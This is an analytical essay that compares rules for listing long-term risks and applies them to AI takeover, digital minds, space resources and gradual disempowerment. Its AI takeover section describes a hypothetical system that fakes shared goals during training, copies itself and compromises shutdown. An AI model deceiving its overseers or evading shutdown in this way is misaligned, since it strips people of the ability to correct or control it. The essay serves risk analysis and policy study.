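| Entry | Bostrom (2002) | Ord (2020) | MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) | MacAskill and Assadi (2026) |
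|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control to AI | Bang or shriek | About 1 in 10 | Yes | Yes, as a handover of control and as the choice of the first AGI systems' goals |
| Engineered pathogens | Bang | About 1 in 30 | Yes | Not among the lock-in events |
| A small group that controls AI | Shriek | No separate row | Yes | Covered by calls to distribute power over AGI |
| World government | Crunch or shriek | No separate row | Yes | Yes |
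| Loss of democracy in powerful countries | No | No separate row | Yes | Yes |
| Treatment of digital minds | No | No separate row | Yes | Yes |
| Division of space | Whimper, as a colonization race | No separate row | Yes | Yes |

Bostrom's 2002 list already included world government and a race to colonize space, but only in forms that would waste nearly all of humanity's potential. The later lists also include milder versions, such as a world government that makes the future 5% worse.

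### Ten choices under the four rules

The next table applies the rules to ten choices. "Disputed" means reasonable people could disagree about whether the choice meets the rule, usually because they disagree about what would happen or what has value.

| Choice | Human extinction | End of civilization | Existential catastrophe | Lasting change | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploying powerful AI systems whose goals nobody understands | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Yes | The systems could take over, but a machine civilization might continue |
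| Handing AI research to AI | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Yes | People could lose the ability to check each new system |
| Setting the values of the first highly capable systems | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Later systems and institutions may copy those values |
| Concentrating AI power in one state or firm | Disputed | No | Yes | Yes | Its leaders could become impossible to remove, but ending a race might prevent an accident |
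| Fixing the legal status of digital minds | Disputed | No | Disputed | Yes | Digital minds could vastly outnumber people |
| Allocating space resources | No | No | Disputed | Yes | The first owners may be able to keep what they claim |
| Founding a world governing body | Disputed | Disputed | Yes | Yes | It could prevent attacks but might become a permanent tyranny |
| Letting democracy decline in a leading country | No | No | Disputed | Yes | Automated armies could make a temporary ruler permanent |
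| Releasing a dangerous biological capability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nobody can withdraw the knowledge |
| Slowing AI development, or failing to | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Yes | The pace determines how much time people have to make AI safe |

All ten choices qualify under the lasting-change rule only if institutions and values can become permanent. Someone who doubts that they can would remove the choices about digital minds, space and democracy, and would keep the others only to the extent that they affect extinction.

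The biological capability is the only entry that clearly meets every rule. Bostrom describes how Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice accidentally produced a mousepox virus that killed all the unvaccinated mice it infected and half of the vaccinated ones. The researchers soon published their work, although scientists suspected that a similar change would make human smallpox deadlier. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that an engineered pathogen could kill most people on Earth, but the evidence on recovery suggests that the survivors would probably rebuild. The case for listing this capability under the extinction and civilization rules therefore depends on a pathogen, or a series of them, leaving too few survivors to recover.

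Even the virus entry could become disputed if AI systems one day ran factories and power stations without human help, because a virus that killed every human would then leave a machine civilization behind. Anyone writing a list to protect humanity would still want to include the virus.

Some of the questions involved in setting an AI system's values are constitutional. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a system instructed to obey both the US Constitution and the President. Its designers have to decide what it should do if an order from the President might conflict with the Constitution, and how sure of the conflict it must be before it refuses. Their answer is easy to revise while the system only gives advice, but much harder to revise once the system commands an army, because the President may want to keep a rule that favours him.

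The same development changes the case for listing democratic decline. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who could desert or overthrow them. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a loyal force of drones and robots would remove this check. A coup that people could have reversed within twenty years in the last century might therefore become permanent. The entry is disputed under the catastrophe rule because democratic decline would still take several steps to become permanent, and a country that lost its democracy in 2030 might regain it in 2035.

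### AI takeover

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how an AI takeover could start with apparently good behaviour. A system more capable than its supervisors might pretend to share their goals during training because it expected to gain power later. By the time anyone discovered the deception, the system might have made many copies of itself and compromised the means of shutting it down.

What the system did next would decide which rules applied:

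| What follows the takeover | Human extinction | End of civilization | Existential catastrophe | Lasting change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone and creates nothing of value | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI kills everyone and fills the galaxy with happy beings | Yes | No | Disputed | Yes, unless the new future is almost exactly as good as the old one |
| AI keeps a few humans alive and creates nothing of value | No | No | Yes | Yes |
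| AI keeps everyone comfortable and permanently makes the future 10% worse | No | No | No | Yes |

The civilization rule excludes all four takeovers if a busy society of machines counts as a civilization. Bostrom's giant calculating device tests that assumption. While the device works on its problem, it is an intelligence that came from Earth and can do mathematics. If it stops when it finds the answer, nothing remains that most people would call a civilization. The rule would then list the takeover only because the machine's goal happened to have an end point.

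A supporter of the civilization rule could require the successors to be conscious, as Greaves does, or to have good lives. But the rule would then face the same disputes as the definitions of extinction in the 2025 debate, and it would lose its main advantage over the catastrophe rule.

The extinction rule is easier to apply but leaves out some of the worst takeovers. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI will take over and waste the future, and that it would spare some humans in four out of five of those cases. The risk of existential catastrophe is then 10%, but the risk of extinction is only 2%. Engineers could reduce the risk of extinction to almost zero by training AI to preserve a few thousand people. A list that recorded only extinction would then show the problem as nearly solved, even though humanity would be just as likely to lose control of its future.

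The catastrophe rule handles the worthless futures best. It is harder to apply to the galaxy of happy beings, because people who care equally about all happy lives might consider that future a success, apart from the killing, while those who want humanity to continue as a shared project would consider it a disaster. We can list the deployment of systems with unknown goals without settling this disagreement, because we have no assurance beforehand that such a system would create anything good.

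### The legal status of digital minds

Nobody knows what would make an AI system conscious. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect companies to build vast numbers of systems before people agree on whether any of them can feel. They also expect two commercial pressures to confuse the evidence. Customers want companions and assistants that seem human, so companies will make systems that act as if they have feelings. But companies will also benefit if their systems say that they enjoy serving people and do not want rights.

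People could therefore treat conscious AI systems much like factory-farmed chickens, which are bred for rapid growth. They could also pass laws to protect systems that experience nothing, which could waste resources and give those systems power.

That transfer could be very large if AI systems had political rights. Suppose a country with 50 million voters gives one vote to every running copy of an AI system. A company running 60 million copies could immediately outvote all the human voters. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that this rule would give the most power to whichever digital beings copied themselves fastest. They think digital minds with moral standing should probably have political representation, but they do not know what form it should take.

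The law has no direct connection with human extinction, but it could affect the chance of an AI takeover. An AI system that could own property and bring lawsuits might have less reason to deceive people or seize power. But these rights would also give it resources that could make a takeover easier, and concern for its welfare might rule out some ways of controlling it. Since the law could either lower or raise the chance of a takeover, it is unclear whether the extinction rule would list it.

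Under the catastrophe rule, whether the treatment of digital minds belongs on the list depends on how many there will be and how badly people might treat them. A future in which nearly all minds were digital and suffered permanently would clearly qualify, but a law that made digital minds' lives somewhat worse would not.

Such a law could still qualify under the lasting-change rule. Suppose digital minds would account for 90% of the future's value, and a bad law would reduce the value of their lives by a tenth. If the law were permanent, the future would lose 9% of its value. A 2% chance of permanence would make the expected loss 0.18%, which is above the threshold, while a 1% chance would make it 0.09%, just below. A modest disagreement about how likely the law is to be permanent can therefore decide whether it is listed.

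Legislatures can amend most laws, so the entry needs a reason to expect this one to last. Votes mistakenly given to digital minds would be hard to withdraw because their holders could vote against the change. A temporary law that includes votes might therefore be much harder to end than one that only protects welfare. A mistaken refusal of rights could also last if companies trained each new generation of systems to accept it and the systems' statements then persuaded people that nothing was wrong.

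MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest some measures that do not require settling whether a system is conscious. Designers might have to build minds that can report their interests accurately, refuse tasks for good reasons and say that they want to leave their situation. Anyone can restart a digital mind from a saved copy, so the law might also forbid people to reload one that had objected. These protections would be much easier to revise than a decision to give digital minds the vote, but they would carry some risk because a system that can refuse tasks is harder to control.

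### The first allocation of space resources

Within the solar system, companies could mine asteroids and collect sunlight, of which the Earth receives only about one part in two billion. MacAskill and Moorhouse fear that one country could turn a brief technological lead into lasting dominance by taking these resources first. They compare this to Russia, whose territory grew fiftyfold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because of its better military technology. Russia has since had two revolutions and lost an empire, but it remains powerful largely because of the land it kept.

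Perhaps 10 billion galaxies are reachable. A small probe could carry the information and machinery needed to build a civilization on arrival, so settlers would not have to travel in person. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that accelerating 10 billion one-kilogram probes to 99% of the speed of light would take less energy than the Sun emits in a minute. The probes could reach the ten nearest star systems in about a decade, but would take 30 billion years to reach most of those galaxies.

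An extinction list would leave out both allocations. Rapid settlement might even count as a benefit under that rule, since a disaster on Earth would not kill people living around other stars. The catastrophe rule would include a division that gave nearly everything to people or machines who wasted it, as well as the wasteful colonization race that Bostrom feared. He thought such a race might be difficult or impossible to halt once begun, so preventing it might be the only feasible remedy.

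The lasting-change rule includes much smaller differences. Suppose half of the accessible star systems will go to groups that use them well, and a fairer treaty would raise this share to 51%, making the future 2% better. If the treaty has a 5% chance of determining the permanent division, it improves the future's expected value by 0.1%, which is exactly the threshold. This assumes that distant star systems are easy to defend, which nobody can test yet. If conquest is easy, the first division will matter much less than the balance of power in later centuries.

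The defence argument is also weaker for asteroids than for other stars. Rivals on Earth could attack a mining company's headquarters or tax its profits, so a bad allocation within the solar system would be hard but not impossible to reverse. A list should probably have separate entries for claims near the Earth and missions to other stars.

The two entries also call for different timing. Delaying interstellar missions would lose very little, by Ord's estimate of how slowly galaxies move out of reach. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a treaty could require wide international consent before anyone launches a mission. But an agreement to share the benefits should come soon. A country might prefer a guaranteed fifth of the resources to a one-in-five chance of controlling them all, but it will lose that reason to share once it knows it has won.

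### Losing control without deciding to

Some people could lose control of their future without anyone seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) begins with why economies and governments serve people reasonably well today. People influence them deliberately by voting and choosing what to buy, but these institutions also depend on human work. Governments funded by taxes need productive citizens, and even dictators need soldiers who obey.

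AI could remove this dependence. Wages have made up about 60% of US economic output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI systems did most of the work, people would lose the wages that pay for most of that spending, and governments would have to redistribute income on an unprecedented scale to replace them. Firms would also be under pressure to hand decisions to AI, because a firm that required human approval would be slower than its competitors.

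Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to get food and shelter, which could end in extinction. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich through investments or state payments but control a shrinking share of the economy, until almost all activity serves purposes that mean nothing to them. Because people would survive and civilization would appear to thrive, the extinction rule and the civilization rule would both exclude relative disempowerment. The other two rules would include it, as they would a comfortable plateau.

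The state could tax AI companies and use the money to support everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues argue that citizens would then depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes, much as people in some oil-rich countries do. Their warning is reasonable, but it does not show that redistribution would fail. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. The danger is greatest where institutions are already weak, or where AI also replaces the police and the army.

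Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes another way that small steps could lead to catastrophe. Ord wrote that a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history". Kasirzadeh calls the corresponding view of AI the decisive hypothesis and contrasts it with an accumulative one, in which many smaller harms weaken society until some event causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, where individually minor emissions add up to a major total.

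Her main example is set in 2040. Fabricated videos have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals hack household devices and use networks of them to attack power grids. Surveillance has made people afraid to speak freely, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Society might survive any one of these problems, but together they leave it unable to withstand a further shock.

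Kasirzadeh gives good reasons to think that such harms could reinforce one another. The claim that a resulting collapse would be permanent needs more support, because most writers on the subject expect survivors to rebuild. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, people fail to recover their influence because the systems that replaced them keep working, so their argument does not require a collapse.

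*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that both accounts assume technological progress will continue without interruption while human influence declines. If mass unemployment led to riots, or to a government that banned the systems responsible, AI progress might stop before people lost control. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that companies could use their wealth to influence voters and politicians first. Which happens sooner may depend on the speed of the change, because people who lose their jobs over two years are more likely to notice and resist than people whose influence declines over fifty years.

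Gradual loss of influence is hard to include in a list of decisions. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies it as unintentional, involving many agents, and not caused by any single agent or event. A list compiled by assessing each decision separately could therefore omit it. Suppose a thousand firms and ministries each make a change that permanently reduces the future's expected value by 0.01%. Each change is far below the 0.1% threshold, but together they reduce that value by about 9.5%.

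The threshold should therefore apply to groups of related decisions. *Beyond Existential Risk* allows this because its wording covers events and all the decisions that surround them. The entry could name the collective failure to set limits and include a measure that shows when time is running out. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of economic output that comes from AI and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. A government could commit in advance to holding an inquiry once either figure passed a certain level. People would still argue about the right level, but they would do so while they had the power to act on the answer.

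### When the rules give conflicting advice

A choice can reduce one permanent risk and increase another. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that some people want a single project to develop AGI, because companies and countries racing each other have reason to neglect safety. But a single project would give enormous power to whoever ran it.

Suppose several rival projects would create a 10% chance of an AI takeover that wastes the future, and half of such takeovers would kill everyone. There is also a 1% chance of a permanent dictatorship that makes the future worthless. A single project would reduce the chance of takeover to 7% but raise the chance of dictatorship to 3%. It would also permanently reduce political diversity, which makes every other future 5% worse. If a good future is worth 100, the options compare as follows:

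| What people try to improve | Several projects | One project | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of human extinction | 5% | 3.5% | One project |
| Chance that civilization ends | 0% | 0% | No difference |
| Chance of existential catastrophe | 11% | 10% | One project |
| Expected value of the future | 89 | 85.5 | Several projects |

If the single project raised the chance of dictatorship to 5% instead, the total risk of catastrophe would be 12%, and having several projects would be better by that standard too. The single project would be better only on extinction risk. The same problem arises in Strong World Government, except that here the danger people want to avoid comes from AI itself.

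The example does not show that rival projects are better. Someone who thought a race raised the chance of takeover to 30% would reach the opposite conclusion under every rule except the one about civilization, under which there would still be no difference. But someone who lists only extinction will never record the added chance of dictatorship, so they will not know there is anything to weigh.

Surveillance creates a similar conflict. AI that monitors communications could find a terrorist making a virus, but it could also find everyone who opposes the government. A government could reduce the conflict by limiting what the system may search for and letting independent inspectors check it. Under the extinction rule, the government would have no reason to adopt these limits unless they made the system better at finding terrorists.

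Whether slowing AI development is a safe choice under every rule depends on how it is done. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the leading country could build a large lead, which would let it proceed carefully. That would concentrate power, at least for a time, so they want the leader to make a credible promise to share the benefits. They also suggest requiring safety tests before companies release new systems, though without international agreement this could favour countries that did not require them. Another of their proposals is to start the intelligence explosion earlier, so that the fastest changes are spread over a longer period. This would give people more time during the transition but less time before it, so it is hard to recommend to anyone who thinks we do not yet know how to control such systems.

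A government can lift a slowdown later, while a failure to slow down may be impossible to correct. This difference supports caution, but during a slowdown people will die of diseases that AI might have helped to cure. A ban that a world authority enforced forever could itself cause permanent stagnation.

### Which choices can wait

Someone could accept the lasting-change rule and still argue for a short list, because the only choice to worry about now is how to make AI safe. On this view, if AI systems become far more capable than people and do what we want, we could ask them how to divide space and treat digital minds. If they do not do what we want, our plans for those matters will be irrelevant.

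MacAskill and Moorhouse think some problems can wait until better AI systems can advise on them. Technologies that reshape people's preferences will probably arrive late, so there is little value in preparing for them now. But other problems will arrive before that advice does. A group could use only moderately capable AI to seize a government, and would then decide what to ask the better systems that came later. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to arise sooner than an AI takeover, because AI can seize power more easily with help from people who already have some.

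Other choices are already under way. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in March 2025, governments were setting the first norms for autonomous weapons, which could affect how many drones they build later. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expected major new agreements on space by around 2027. The last significant agreement had lasted almost unchanged for nearly 60 years, so the next one could still apply when companies can mine asteroids on a large scale, though its negotiators may think they are making rules for a small industry.

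In 2026, MacAskill and Assadi suggested international agreements to regulate AI or cap the computing power available to develop it, which would give humanity more time to deliberate. They also proposed a temporary ban on settling or acquiring resources in space. Such measures would postpone several entries in the table at once, an advantage over separate campaigns for each. However, they would require rival countries to trust one another's figures, and none of these proposals solves that problem.

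AI is taking over AI research in small steps. Companies already use AI systems to write code for the next ones, and no single task marks when people give up control. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose agreeing on a clear sign that an intelligence explosion has begun, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers. That measure would be hard to define, since a system might write most of the code while people still chose every experiment. But researchers have a reason to agree on a sign early. They can now refuse to work for a company that takes unacceptable risks, and that threat will be much weaker once the company can replace them.
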